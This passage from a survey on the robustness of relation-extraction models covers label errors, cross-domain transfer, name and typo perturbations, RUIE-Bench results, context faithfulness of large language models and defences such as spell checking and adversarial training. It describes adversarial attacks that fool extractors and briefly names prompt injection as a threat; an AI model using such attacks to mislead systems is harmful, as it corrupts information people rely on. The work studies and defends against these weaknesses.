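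However, the datasets differ in other ways. About 17% of the first entities in TACRED-RE are pronouns, compared with almost none in NYT. The two entities in a sentence are also further apart in TACRED-RE, by about 12 words compared with 8 in NYT. The TACRED-RE subset is larger, with 27,000 sentences to NYT's 10,000, but size can't be the whole explanation, because NYT had more examples of places lived (2,016 to 1,735) and places of birth (437 to 229), and LLaMA still transferred badly on both. A cleaner test would be to train a model on the same NYT sentences with corrected labels. When Stoica and colleagues did this for TACRED, SpanBERT gained six points.

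### How much of the fall comes from the text?

A lower score on a second dataset can come from faulty labels, different definitions of the relations, a different "no relation" class, or the new text itself. This is an old problem. *All-paths graph kernel for protein-protein interaction extraction with evaluation of cross-corpus learning* describes collections of biomedical text that differ in which entities are marked, what counts as an interaction, and what share of entity pairs interact.

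Label errors explain a large part of the fall from TACRED-RE to NYT. LLaMA's F1 for place of birth was 0.60 when trained on NYT and 0.04 when trained on TACRED-RE. This relation alone accounts for 9 of the 25 points lost. One NYT sentence reports that Henryk Tomaszewski died at his home in Warsaw but is labeled place of birth. The label on another gives Chicago as Arne Duncan's birthplace, although the text mentions only that he ran the city's public schools.

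A model can score better on a new dataset for the wrong reason if its training data contains similar errors. On the four labels that all three datasets share, LLaMA scored 0.65 on NYT after training on Biographical and 0.55 after training on TACRED-RE. But the version trained on Biographical also gave Chicago as Duncan's birthplace.

Errors in training labels have a different effect from errors in test labels. TACRED-RE's labels are cleaner, so many of the facts the NYT-trained model missed there were actually stated in the text. A user of that model would lose them.

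Bassignana and Plank (2022), in *What Do You Mean by Relation Extraction?*, examined the effect of definitions using two scientific datasets, SemEval-2018 and SciERC, that share 307 research abstracts. For the relation types the datasets have in common, one has 1,071 labeled relations in these abstracts and the other has 1,922. Only 394 entity pairs are labeled in both, and the two labels conflict for 67 of them.

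A convolutional model scored 40.3 on the SemEval-2018 test when trained with that dataset's own labels and 34.8 when trained with SciERC's. On the SciERC test, it scored 34.3 with SciERC's labels and 31.4 with SemEval-2018's. Switching to the other dataset's labels thus lowered the score by about 3 to 5.5 points. The comparison included only pairs that have a relation, so it left out the biggest disagreement between the datasets, which is whether a pair is related at all.

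*Improving Information Extraction with Learned Queries* (2026) tested fine-tuned event extraction models on three new datasets and found a loss of similar size. With the larger model, fine-tuning raised F1 from 49.2 to 56.7 on one dataset but lowered it from 58.3 to 52.9 on GENEVA, whose labels include several mentions of the same participant. Recall there fell by 21 points, while precision rose slightly.

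"No relation" also means different things in different datasets. Arzt and colleagues treated Biographical's "Other" class as "no relation", but it includes the sentence "Ida Freund was born in Austria", so a model that correctly identifies her birthplace is marked wrong. LLaMA trained on TACRED-RE had an F1 of 0.78 on this class. A perfect score would raise its average F1 over four labels by only about 5 points, about half of the 10 points it lost on Biographical.

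*Goldsmith* (2026) describes a system that refines labelling instructions, and its prompts show how much detail a workable definition needs. The first prompt for one dataset covered "no relation" in half a sentence. The final prompt rules out relations that rest on background knowledge, a shared topic or two names appearing together, and makes "no relation" the default in doubtful cases.

The share of unrelated pairs changes F1 even if everyone agrees on the definition. Suppose an extractor finds 60% of the true relations and wrongly reports a relation for 5% of unrelated pairs. If p is the share of pairs that have a relation, then

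precision = 0.6p / (0.6p + 0.05(1 − p))

When p is 50%, the same extractor has a precision of 92% and an F1 of 73. When p is 20%, roughly the share in TACRED, precision is 75% and F1 is 67. When p is 4%, the share in the NYT10 test set, precision drops to 33% and F1 to 43. A system that checks every pair of names in a document will probably be closer to the 4% case.

New topics seem to reduce accuracy less when the labelling rules stay the same. Bassignana and Plank also trained a model on abstracts about language processing and tested it on other fields within SciERC. It scored 69.9 on language processing itself, 76.8 on machine learning, 76.1 on computer vision and 65.2 on speech. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) covers a related task, extracting what two texts share and where they conflict. Leaving one kind of news out of the training data made little difference, but leaving out peer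 reviews lowered scores by 4.8 to 6.7 points.

Together, birthplace labels and different definitions could explain about half of the 25 points lost between TACRED-RE and NYT. New wording might account for up to 7 points, and unfamiliar names for another 7 to 10, based on the random replacements in the previous section. These estimates are rough because most of the figures come from other datasets and the causes overlap.

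### Other subjects, sources and years

*CrossRE* (Bassignana and Plank, 2022) was designed for testing across domains and uses one set of 17 relations for news, politics, science, music, literature and artificial intelligence. Bassignana and Plank trained a separate model for each domain on 100 to 164 sentences and got macro F1 scores from 16.5 on news to 39.2 on music. These scores show how hard each domain is with that amount of training data, but they don't measure transfer from one domain to another.

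Bassignana, Gascou and colleagues (2024), in *How to Encode Domain Information in Relation Classification*, added over 3,300 news relations and trained one model on all six domains. The model still scored lowest on news, at 24.7, compared with 34.1 to 44.6 on the other domains. The training set had almost as many news relations as relations about artificial intelligence, so a shortage of examples is not the main reason. The news text comes from Reuters and is mostly headlines and short reports, whereas the other five domains come from Wikipedia, so a new source may reduce accuracy more than a new subject does.

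Some relations also vary in meaning between domains more than others. "Part of" can link a song to an album or a task to a research field, and its F1 rose from 32.8 to 35.5 when the model's input included a marker for the sentence's domain. The marker made almost no difference for physical location, which means much the same in every domain.

For a wider test, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*MMUIE*, March 2026) built a dataset of long documents from 34 domains with 456 relation types. Both sentence-level extractors and advanced language models did poorly on it, but a model fine-tuned on the dataset transferred well between domains.

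Text also changes over time. *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021) measured the effect on eight language tasks. Over five years, F1 fell by as much as 40 points for identifying political affiliation on Twitter, and by as little as 1 point for predicting the ratings of Yelp reviews. None of the eight tasks was relation extraction. The usual ways of saying that two people are married probably change slowly, but the people in the news change quickly, so extractors that rely on names should lose accuracy faster.

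In a complete system, the components that run before the relation classifier can also lose accuracy on text from a new source. *HunFlair2 in a cross-corpus evaluation of biomedical named entity recognition* compares published scores for BERN2, a tool that finds biomedical names and matches them to database entries. Its score for chemicals was 96.6 on text from the same collection as its training data and 43.4 on a different collection. If the system misses or misidentifies a chemical, the relation classifier can't correct the error.

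### Relations across whole documents

Document-level extractors look for relations between every pair of entities in a text, including those a reader must infer from several sentences. The main test sets are DocRED, drawn from Wikipedia, and Re-DocRED, which adds many relations that DocRED's annotators missed.

In *On the Robustness of Document-Level Relation Extraction Models to Entity Name Variations*, Meng, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested three such extractors on documents with new entity names. Their program linked each entity to Wikidata, looked up its exact type, such as "boy band" or "record label", and replaced the entity with a random one of the same type. If a document used two names for a company, the replacement also had two. The program changed over 92% of the entities and made five versions of each document. Because it chose replacements at random rather than searching for names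 that would cause errors, the test is closer to text from a new source than to an attack.

The best model's F1 fell from 79.3 to 57.0 on Re-DocRED, and across all models and both datasets the relative loss was 21% to 31%. As in the transfer from NYT, the models mainly missed relations. For one BERT-based model, precision fell only from 84.6% to 81.5%, but recall fell from 65.5% to 37.3%. Its F1 fell by 22% for entity pairs that appear together in a sentence and by 41% for pairs that never do.

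This is a much larger loss than the 7 to 10 points for random name changes in single sentences. One likely reason is that nearly every name in the document changed, not just two. The new names were also more obscure. The median entity appeared in 81 Wikidata relations before the change and 13 after it, and the share of names that also occurred in the training data fell from 27% to 7%. Text about well-known people and companies would probably cause a smaller loss.

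The original scores may have depended on names. Chen, Chen and Zhou (2023), in *Did the Models Understand Documents?*, found that extractors could reach an F1 of 53 on DocRED from the names of the two entities alone, about 85% of their normal score. Annotators also marked the words that serve as evidence for 7,342 facts in 699 documents. When Chen and colleagues hid these words, the models still gave 79% to 89% of their original answers, even though the evidence was gone.

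In one example, a model correctly identified the gymnast Věra Čáslavská as a Czech citizen. People relied on a phrase about the team "establishing their nation" as a challenger to the Soviet women. The tokens that most influenced the model included "and", "1960" and a comma.

### Does robustness to attack carry over to new text?

Chen and colleagues came closest to measuring both for relation extraction. They tested six extractors under several attacks and on DocRED-Scratch, a set of 96 DocRED documents. Other researchers had relabelled these documents from scratch because the original labelling method favoured well-known entities and common relations. The first and last two columns are F1 scores, and the middle two are the percentages of reported relations that stayed the same.

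| Model | DocRED | Answers kept after a synonym swap | Answers kept with evidence hidden | Names shuffled | DocRED-Scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLOP with BERT | 61.1 | 93.5 | 79.4 | 14.2 | 40.6 |
| ATLOP with RoBERTa | 63.2 | 96.0 | 83.0 | 17.5 | 42.1 |
| DocuNet | 63.9 | 97.2 | 83.2 | 18.6 | 42.8 |
| SSAN | 62.1 | 98.3 | 85.5 | 22.7 | 48.7 |
| EIDER | 64.3 | 97.9 | 85.4 | 23.0 | 50.0 |
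| KD | 67.1 | 98.7 | 88.7 | 20.4 | 45.8 |

All six models look very robust to synonyms, but they also kept most of their answers when the evidence was removed. A model that predicted relations from the names alone would pass every synonym test that left the names unchanged, but it would do badly on a source with unfamiliar names.

Shuffling the names within each document ranks the six models in the same order as DocRED-Scratch. Hiding the evidence nearly reverses that order, as the models that withdrew the most answers scored lowest on DocRED-Scratch. This conflicts with Chen and colleagues' own view that models generalise better when they rely on the same words as people. ATLOP with BERT relied on words most like those people rely on, but it had the lowest DocRED-Scratch score.

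Six models are too few to settle the question. DocRED-Scratch has new labels for the same kind of Wikipedia text, so it doesn't test a new source. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a test set with a different distribution. Meng and colleagues point out that shuffling can also put a person's name where a country belongs, which makes some of the original labels wrong.

Research on other tasks doesn't show a consistent link between adversarial and out-of-distribution robustness either. Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, measured both in the same language models. The correlation was neutral for the smaller LLaMA 2 model, negative for the larger one and positive for Mixtral. Methods designed to improve one kind of robustness gave limited help with the other. The survey *Measure and Improve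 Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) cites earlier evidence that robustness to artificial changes may bring little or no robustness to natural ones.

An experiment with image classifiers suggests that training a model to resist attacks can reduce its accuracy on ordinary data from a new source. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) tested models trained this way. Relative to their starting scores, they lost more accuracy than ordinary models on photographs with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints, but not on images that kept the familiar background cues. The training had made them rely more on those cues. Similarly, an extractor trained to resist synonym swaps while the entities stay fixed could come to rely more on names, which would make it less reliable on text about people absent from its training data.

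## Are large language models more robust extractors?

Most extractors discussed so far choose from a set of labels fixed during training. A large language model writes its answer as text and has learned from far more text than any relation dataset contains. It might therefore cope better with new wording and unfamiliar names, but it can also make errors that a classifier can't.

### Written answers instead of fixed labels

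An extraction prompt lists the permitted relations, and it usually also defines them and describes the output format. If a sentence says that Bill Nelson, the NASA administrator, announced a mission, the model should write a triple such as (Bill Nelson, works for, NASA). It usually has to find both names as well as the relation, and it can write a relation that isn't on the list. Fine-tuning on thousands of labelled sentences makes the output more regular, so format errors mainly affect prompted models.

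Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2023), in *Revisiting Relation Extraction in the era of Large Language Models*, prompted a 2022 version of GPT-3 with 12 to 20 solved examples. For the NYT dataset, they left the definitions of its 24 relations out of the prompt to save space, and about 10.6% of the answers were empty or invalid. Flan-T5, a much smaller model, produced over 120 made-up relation names on CoNLL04, which has only five relations.

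Language models can also omit relations because they may stop before listing every one in the text, whereas a classifier labels every marked pair. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ProUIE*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model and report that the errors left after two rounds of training were mostly structural. The model often named the right relation type but gave a wrong entity or left one out, or it added redundant triples.

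A language model can also invent a relation that the text doesn't support, and limiting it to a fixed list of relations may encourage this. In an example from *GenRES* (2024), a model limited in this way output "place founded" for Peter Munk and Toronto, which the text didn't support. *TRIAGE* (2026) therefore checks separately whether the text supports a triple, whether the triple follows the permitted relations and entity types, and whether it contradicts other triples. An invented triple can easily pass the second and third checks.

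### What counts as a correct answer

Some tests, including the biomedical ones in *Benchmarking GPT-5 for biomedical natural language processing* (2025), still mark the entities in advance and require one label from a list, so researchers can score a language model like a classifier. Other tests compute F1 over whole triples. In *Calibrated Typed Decisions for Entity, Relation, and Event Extraction* (2026), a prediction counts only if both entity names and the relation type match the answer key.

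Scores from models that must find the entities themselves are not comparable with scores from models that are given them. The model that Liu and colleagues trained has an F1 of 68.6 on SemEval, far below R-BERT's 87.7 in the 2021 study, but R-BERT did not have to find the entities. For this reason, *GLiNER-Relex* (2026) treats scores with supplied entities as an upper bound.

Exact matching also rejects some correct answers. For a CoNLL04 sentence in which Charles Guiteau shoots President Garfield, the answer key has (Guiteau, kill, Garfield). GPT-3 produced (Garfield, shot by, Guiteau), which counted as an error. When Wadhwa and colleagues had crowd workers review such cases, the workers accepted about half of GPT-3's apparent false positives on CoNLL04 and a dataset of drug side effects. They also judged that about a third of its apparent omissions were not errors.

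With these corrections, GPT-3 scored 76.5 on CoNLL04, slightly above the 75.4 scored by the best earlier model trained on the full dataset. But the earlier model's score seems to come from exact matching, so the comparison favours GPT-3.

Scores also suffer when the answer key writes a name differently from the text. According to *When Does Consistency Pay Off?* (2026), even a perfect model that copied every name from the text could reach only about 0.95 on DocRED for this reason, or 0.97 after a correction to the scoring. *A Domain-Specific Curated Benchmark for Entity and Document-Level Relation Extraction* (2026) offers a remedy by comparing database entries instead of strings, so that "Parkinson" matches "Parkinson's disease" if both link to the same entry.

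Exact matching seems to penalise generative models more than classifiers. *Beyond Exact Match* (2024) found this for event extraction, where accepting answers with the same meaning raised average precision by over 20%. But language models are not yet dependable substitutes for human judges. In *Improving Automatic Evaluation of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Biomedical Relation Extraction* (2025), no judge model matched the human counts of correct relations in more than 60% of free-form answers.

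In a robustness test, a change to the text can therefore lower the score just by changing how the model writes a name.

### How RUIE-Bench alters a sentence

*Towards Robust Universal Information Extraction* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces RUIE-Bench, a test built to compare language models with older extractors. Its 12,700 samples cover three tasks: recognising names, extracting relations and detecting events, which means finding the word that signals an event, such as "visited". The test uses 14 kinds of perturbation, which are variants of five basic changes, counted separately for each task.

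The relation part starts from 800 sentences. Of these, 570 come from NYT and 230 from ACE05, a collection with six relation types. Each sentence appears in four altered versions:

- **Replaced triple:** GPT-4 replaces both names with others of the same type and leaves the relation alone. "Ohio State Coach Jim Tressel" becomes "Michigan State Coach John Smith".
- **Extended sentence:** GPT-4 adds related material that states no new relation. A sentence about a Russian medal winner gains the words "showcasing his exceptional skills in the competition".
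- **Typos:** A program misspells one to three of the longer and less common words, as in "poliecman".
- **Lower case:** A program removes every capital except the first letter of the sentence.

People checked the results, discarded faulty samples and had them regenerated. Where a change was impossible, Zhu and colleagues kept the original sentence, so the measured losses may be slightly too small. The program made each change without using the models under test. RUIE-Bench therefore measures the effect of ordinary variation, whereas TextFooler searches for the changes that most harm a model's performance.

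For names and events, GPT-4 also replaced up to four context words. Zhu and colleagues did not do this for relations because new context words could destroy the relation. That avoids invalid examples such as "theater of literary manuscripts", but the relation scores therefore don't measure how the models handle synonyms, which caused most of the losses in the earlier attacks.

### Relation scores before and after the changes

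Zhu and colleagues tested 22 models: 14 language models prompted with ten solved examples, four models fine-tuned for several extraction tasks, and four older extractors, only one of which handles relations. This table gives the year and relation F1 of ten of them. Newer models have replaced all the prompted ones.

| Model | Type | Unaltered | Names replaced | Extended | Typos | Lower case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
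| PFN (2021) | Older extractor | 76.3 | 58.6 | 73.8 | 68.4 | 20.4 |
| UIE (2022) | Fine-tuned | 84.1 | 63.3 | 81.1 | 77.0 | 35.9 |
| InstructUIE (2023) | Fine-tuned | 68.4 | 48.3 | 66.3 | 61.6 | 56.1 |
| KnowCoder-7B (2024) | Fine-tuned | 84.0 | 57.3 | 80.5 | 76.4 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4-turbo (2023) | Prompted | 33.0 | 30.0 | 31.6 | 26.8 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | Prompted | 17.3 | 15.0 | 15.7 | 13.6 | 2.5 |
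| Qwen2.5-14B (2024) | Prompted | 22.6 | 19.2 | 21.3 | 17.1 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Prompted | 31.3 | 29.0 | 29.6 | 26.2 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Max (2025) | Prompted | 34.9 | 30.9 | 33.9 | 28.3 | 13.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Prompted | 37.4 | 33.1 | 35.4 | 32.2 | 20.6 |

Removing capitals was the most harmful change for PFN, UIE and every prompted model. It cut PFN's score by 73% and GPT-4-turbo's by 86%, but KnowCoder's by only 13% and InstructUIE's by 18%. New names harmed those two models more than any other change did.

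Much of the prompted models' loss on lower-case text is probably due to the scoring. In a printed example from the name-recognition task, the altered sentence and its answer key have "speyer", but both Llama 3 and GLM4-Plus (2024) wrote "Speyer". Exact matching would count this as an error, although a linker would find the right city more easily from the capitalised form. GPT-4-turbo's score for events, which depend mostly on ordinary lower-case words, fell only from 35.8 to 35.7. Zhu and colleagues don't report scores that ignore capitals, so the size of this effect is unknown.

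PFN is different because it marks words in the text and can't restore their capitals. It lost 78.0 of its 81.1 points on the NYT sentences but 1.1 points on ACE05. It had probably learned to find names by their capital letters.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that language models lose less performance than other models when text is altered. For relation extraction, this conclusion depends on the lower-case test. Averaged over all four changes to the text, KnowCoder lost 14%, DeepSeek-R1 19%, PFN 28% and GPT-4-turbo 30%. Without the lower-case test, DeepSeek-R1 lost 10%, GPT-4-turbo 11%, PFN 12% and KnowCoder 15%, so KnowCoder went from the smallest loss to the largest.

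The prompted models differ most clearly from the trained ones when the text contains new names. The six commercial models lost 7% to 13% of their scores, while the five models trained on labelled relations lost 23% to 32%. KnowCoder, a 7-billion-parameter language model, lost the largest share. Most of its loss came from NYT, where its F1 fell by 33.5 points, compared with 9.9 on ACE05.

Faulty labels may explain some of that NYT loss. Gao and colleagues showed that many labels in the related NYT10 test set assert a database fact that the sentence doesn't state. A model that has memorized the names can reproduce such a label, but nobody could recover it from the text once the names change.

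Typos had the opposite effect, lowering the commercial models' scores by 14% to 30% and the trained models' scores by only 8% to 10%. The rules for choosing which words to misspell don't exclude names, so a language model may also have lost points for correcting a misspelled name. Longer sentences did little harm to either group.

The prompted models' small losses are less impressive because their scores were low to begin with. KnowCoder's worst score, 57.3, is 20 points above DeepSeek-R1's best. If a model gets only the easier sentences right, small changes to the text may also overturn fewer of its correct answers.

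But the trained models' lead depends on testing them on familiar datasets. Zhu and colleagues also tested relations from two datasets outside RUIE-Bench, CoNLL04 and GIDS. A version of KnowCoder fine-tuned only on the benchmark's source datasets scored 81.4 on RUIE-Bench but 40.4 on these relations, below DeepSeek-R1's 43.6. Arzt and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 on NYT. Zhu and colleagues' training method, which uses altered sentences, raised KnowCoder's score on CoNLL04 and GIDS.

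They also report that larger models are more robust, based on three sizes of Qwen2.5, but the evidence for relations is thin. The average loss fell only from 28.1% with 3 billion parameters to 27.9% with 7 billion and 26.5% with 14 billion, even though the score on unaltered text rose from 8.9 to 22.6.

### Changed names and reworded text in other tests

Efeoglu and Paschke (2026), in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, tested five small open models on relations that come in opposite pairs, such as "child" and "father". The models were Flan-T5 XL (2022), Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3 (all 2024), and Qwen3-4B (2025). For each of 5,457 sentences, each model chose among the correct relation, its inverse and an unrelated one.

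Efeoglu and Paschke then replaced the names with invented ones or hid them. The tool they used did not recognise every name, so "Niels Bohr and his son Aage" became "Devin Rodriguez and his son Aage". The average F1 fell by 3 to 5 points on sentences from FewRel and by at most about 2 points on those from TekGen, another dataset built from Wikidata.

These losses are smaller than the 7 to 10 points that older extractors lost when researchers replaced names at random. However, the FewRel averages were only 42 to 47 before the change, so these scores had less room to fall.

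The direction of the question affected scores more than the names did. The average FewRel score was 35.0 when the question asked for the relation from one entity to the other, and 54.1 when it asked for the reverse. The answer key may explain part of this gap. In the printed example, the key gives "child" as the relation from Aage to Niels Bohr, but the definition given to the model describes "child" as a relation from parent to child. By that definition, the right answer is "father".

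Prompt wording had an even larger effect on individual models. With the question in the reverse order, adding definitions of the relations raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on FewRel from 2.7 to 69.6, but definitions made no consistent difference across the five models. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) cites earlier evidence that paraphrasing the instructions can change which model ranks higher, so an extraction score reflects both the model and its prompt.

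Rewording the text itself can also cause errors. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) tested six models released between 2022 and 2024 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Gemini 1.5 and Falcon-40B) on sentences about causes and effects. Some did significantly worse when a sentence mentioned the effect before the cause, especially if it had no explicit causal word.

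### The case that scale has removed the old weakness

A model trained on a few thousand labelled sentences may have been exposed to only a few ways of expressing a relation. A large language model's training data contains "caused", "produced" and "triggered" in many contexts, so replacing one word with a synonym should not cause an extraction error.

The best evidence in RUIE-Bench comes from the event task, where GPT-4 did replace the key word (in one example, "visited" became "encountered"). Among the prompted models, DeepSeek-R1's F1 fell from 45.8 to 41.8 (a 9% loss) and GPT-4-turbo's from 35.8 to 33.9 (5%). KnowCoder fell from 72.9 to 53.5 (27%), and EEQA, an older event extractor, fell from 67.5 to 52.7. When GPT-4 changed only the context words, the prompted models lost about 1%, and KnowCoder and EEQA lost about 6%.

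A relation often depends on one verb or noun in the same way, so the result probably applies to relation extraction too. But it doesn't show that scale alone makes extractors robust. KnowCoder is also a large language model, and fine-tuning seems to have made it dependent on the wording and names in its training data. GPT-3.5-turbo (2023), which had no such training, still lost 22% when the key word changed.

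These studies also never ran an adversarial search such as TextFooler against a prompted model on relation sentences. An attacker who can try hundreds of versions of a sentence may still find one that causes an error.

### The case that the weakness has moved

A language model also brings facts from its training to every text it reads. An extractor should report what the text states, even if the model learned something different. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, tested this on Re-TACRED. They took pairs of names whose relation a model could give without any text, and put them into sentences that stated a different relation between entities of the same types. They then calculated

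memorization ratio = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

where p_o is how often the model gave the original relation and p_s is how often it gave the one in the new sentence. A model that always followed the text would score zero. GPT-3.5 (a 2022 version) scored 22.5%, and LLaMA 2 7B (2023) scored 81.6%. The ratio may overstate the role of memory, since a model can sometimes guess a relation from the types of the two entities. With a different prompt and solved examples that contained false facts, GPT-3.5's ratio fell to 11.6%.

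Newer models follow the text far more closely when the prompt tells them to. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) used 200 questions built from Wikidata facts, each with a document that gave a false answer. The study tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 (2024), DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026), with Gemini and Claude each tested in two modes. When told to answer only from the document, the models gave its answer 95% to 99% of the time and never gave the true one.

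Without that instruction, the newest models behave differently. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) gave five models multiple-choice questions that all five could answer correctly on their own, each with a document that supported a wrong answer. On all but one set of questions, the models mostly adopted the document's answer. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 (both 2026) kept their own answers most often. Doing so is useful in an assistant, but an extractor that did it would report what it learned in training instead of what the text states. Only about a third of the answers mentioned the conflict, so a user would often not notice it.

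False facts do less harm in the reverse task, where a model turns triples into sentences. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) found that texts written from false triples scored only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale than texts written from true ones. The scores came from Kimi K3 (2026), a judge model chosen for its agreement with human ratings. With another judge model, the effect was three to four times as large.

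These results suggest that a clear instruction solves most of the problem when the text openly contradicts what the model has learned. Texts that don't mention the relation at all are harder. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a text says only that Bill Gates was born in Seattle. When asked whether he founded Microsoft, GPT-3.5 answered yes, which is true but not supported by the text. Jeripity Venkata's documents always supplied an answer, so the 95% to 99% figure doesn't cover this case, which comes up constantly when a system looks for every relation in a document.

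Large language models may also make errors on different names than older extractors, which did worst on unfamiliar people and companies. Earlier work that Jeripity Venkata cites found that models override a document more often when the fact is well known, so the riskiest entries could be those about famous people, whose details can change after the model is trained.

Language models also read their instructions and the document as one stream of text, so a model can follow instructions hidden in the document. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) lists this form of prompt injection among the main threats to robustness.

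## Which defences help, and by how much?

A defence can correct the text before it reaches the extractor, or it can change how the extractor is trained. Spell checking undoes most attacks that rely on misspelling. New training methods have raised accuracy against word-replacement attacks by about 2 to 18 points in tests that ran new attacks on the improved model, but the attacks still cause errors on more than half of the sentences. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stays the same or rises slightly where researchers report it.

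### Correcting the input

Ul Haq and colleagues ran Google's spell checker on sentences in which their attack had changed characters (*Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Sustainable Neural Relationship Classifiers*). This cut the attack's success rate from about 93% to between 19% and 26% on SemEval, depending on the model, and from about 96% to between 33% and 39% on TACRED.

The spell checker handled inserted and deleted characters best, which apparently made up 37% and 30% of its corrections. It often missed lookalikes, such as "@" in place of "a". The attack was not adapted to the checker, so the test shows the defence at its best. An attacker who expected a spell checker could use only lookalikes.

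Spell checking needs no retraining, but it may also "correct" unusual names. The study gives no scores for unaltered sentences after spell checking, so we don't know whether, or how much, it lowers accuracy on them. Spell checking also can't detect when an attack replaces one correctly spelled word with another, as when it changed "wife" to "bride".

### Retraining on altered sentences

The most direct defence against word replacement is to attack the training sentences, keep their correct labels, and also train the model on the altered versions. Ul Haq and colleagues did this with 2,000 SemEval sentences and 5,000 TACRED sentences, using character and word changes. The table gives accuracy under attack in percent, before and after retraining. Ul Haq and colleagues label these figures success rates, but the "before" values match the accuracies in their main results.

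| Model | Test set | Character changes, before | After | Word changes, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | SemEval | 14.6 | 29.4 | 15.2 | 33.3 |
| LSTM with attention | SemEval | 17.1 | 26.1 | 17.4 | 35.2 |
| R-BERT | SemEval | 22.5 | 32.6 | 20.6 | 38.8 |
| PA-LSTM | TACRED | 12.9 | 27.3 | 14.1 | 27.6 |
| C-GCN with PA-LSTM | TACRED | 13.1 | 32.7 | 18.7 | 32.3 |
| SpanBERT | TACRED | 18.4 | 35.3 | 23.1 | 36.5 |

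Retraining on altered sentences raised accuracy under word changes by about 18 points on SemEval and 13 on TACRED. The added sentences equalled a quarter of SemEval's training set but only 7% of TACRED's, which may explain the difference. The attack also had to change more of the words to fool R-BERT, 17.2% after retraining compared with 14.2% before. Even so, no model got more than 39% of the attacked sentences right.

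Jiang and colleagues report a much better result from adding 5,000 sentences altered by their noun-and-verb attack to the training data. The retrained models classified an average of 71.6% of the attack set correctly. Every model scored below 65% with 1,000 added sentences and above 65% with 4,000.

The two results measure different things. The rise in changed words suggests that Ul Haq and colleagues attacked the retrained models again. Jiang and colleagues reused the sentences that had fooled the old models, and a new model will get many of those right however it was trained. Their transfer results imply that if a BERT model that the attack had not targeted had replaced each attacked model (BertEntity for the sentences that fooled BERT, and BERT for the rest), it would have classified 67% of the sentences correctly on average, without training on any altered sentences. The figure is 57%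 without the sentences aimed at PCNN, a weaker model. A good part of the 71.6% may therefore come from the change of model. The proper control would be a model retrained from scratch on the original data alone.

Both studies also tested their models on the same kind of attack that produced the extra training sentences, and neither reports clean accuracy after retraining. A small experiment in *READ* suggests that the effect on clean text is minor. Li and colleagues retrained FineCL with sentences from BERT-Attack, which resembles BAE. With 1% of the normal training data, F1 on unaltered sentences rose by 2.3 points on SemEval and fell by 0.1 on Re-TACRED. With 10%, it rose by 0.9 on SemEval and fell by 0.5 on Re-TACRED. Differences of this size could easily be chance, though Li and colleagues call the Re-TACRED drop non-trivial.

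Most of the computation goes into making the altered sentences. An attack such as TextFooler queries the model dozens or hundreds of times per sentence, and new altered sentences are needed as the model learns to handle the old ones.

### Training on small changes to word embeddings

A faster method skips the search for real words. It adds a small disturbance directly to the embeddings, the numbers that represent each word inside the model. The gradient shows which disturbance would raise the model's error most, so there is no need to try candidates one by one. The aim is to find model parameters θ that solve

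min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ]

X is the embedded sentence, y its correct label, δ the disturbance, L the loss (a measure of error), and E the average over the training data. The inner part looks for the disturbance no larger than ε that increases the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the model to reduce the loss under that disturbance.

Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a deep network, so the usual method, projected gradient descent or PGD, approaches it in steps:

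g_t = ∇_δ L(f_θ(X + δ_t), y)

δ_{t+1} = Π( δ_t + α × g_t / ‖g_t‖ )

Each step moves δ a distance α in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If δ is then longer than ε, the projection Π shortens it to length ε and keeps its direction. For example, if ε is 0.4 and a step takes δ to a length of 0.5, Π shortens it to 0.4.

*RanAT4BIE* (Chen, Lv and Su, 2025) measures training compute in forward passes, where one pass means running a sentence through the model once. Computing gradients takes about two more, so ordinary training takes 3 units per sentence. Adversarial training with S steps takes 3 + 3S, which is 12 units for three steps, or four times as much. *RanAT4BIE* perturbs only a random half of the batches, which lowers the average to 3 + 1.5S. The paper claims a saving of up to 50%, but the saving approaches that figure only when the number of steps is very large. With three steps,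 it is 37.5%.

In image recognition, this kind of training tends to lower clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues cite losses of 7.8% and 19% on two standard image tests. On text, it more often helps. In their tests on biomedical relations, F1 rose from 77.2 to an average of 78.9 on ChemProt, and from 82.4 to 82.9 on a set of drug interactions. A version that takes half the computation did about as well. The size of the ChemProt gain is uncertain, because a separate table in the paper gives higher scores for the same four training methods, up to 81.1. One explanation they mention is that ordinary fine-tuning erases some of the general language patterns a model learned in pre-training, and that the disturbances slow this loss. They did not test their extractors under attack.

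### How READ treats names and context

Li and colleagues tested their defence, READ, which they designed for relation extraction after finding that attacks on names succeeded more often than attacks on other words. READ adds two disturbances to each word, δ for the whole sentence and η for the individual word. It stores the η values in two tables, one for words inside entities and one for words in the context, so "Washington" can have a different η in a marked name than elsewhere in the text.

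READ also leaves a random 10% to 15% of the context words alone:

x′_i = x_i for context words left clean, and x_i + δ + η_i for all others

The limit ε applies to the whole sentence, so leaving some context words undisturbed allows a larger disturbance to the names. It also gives the model some clean context to learn from.

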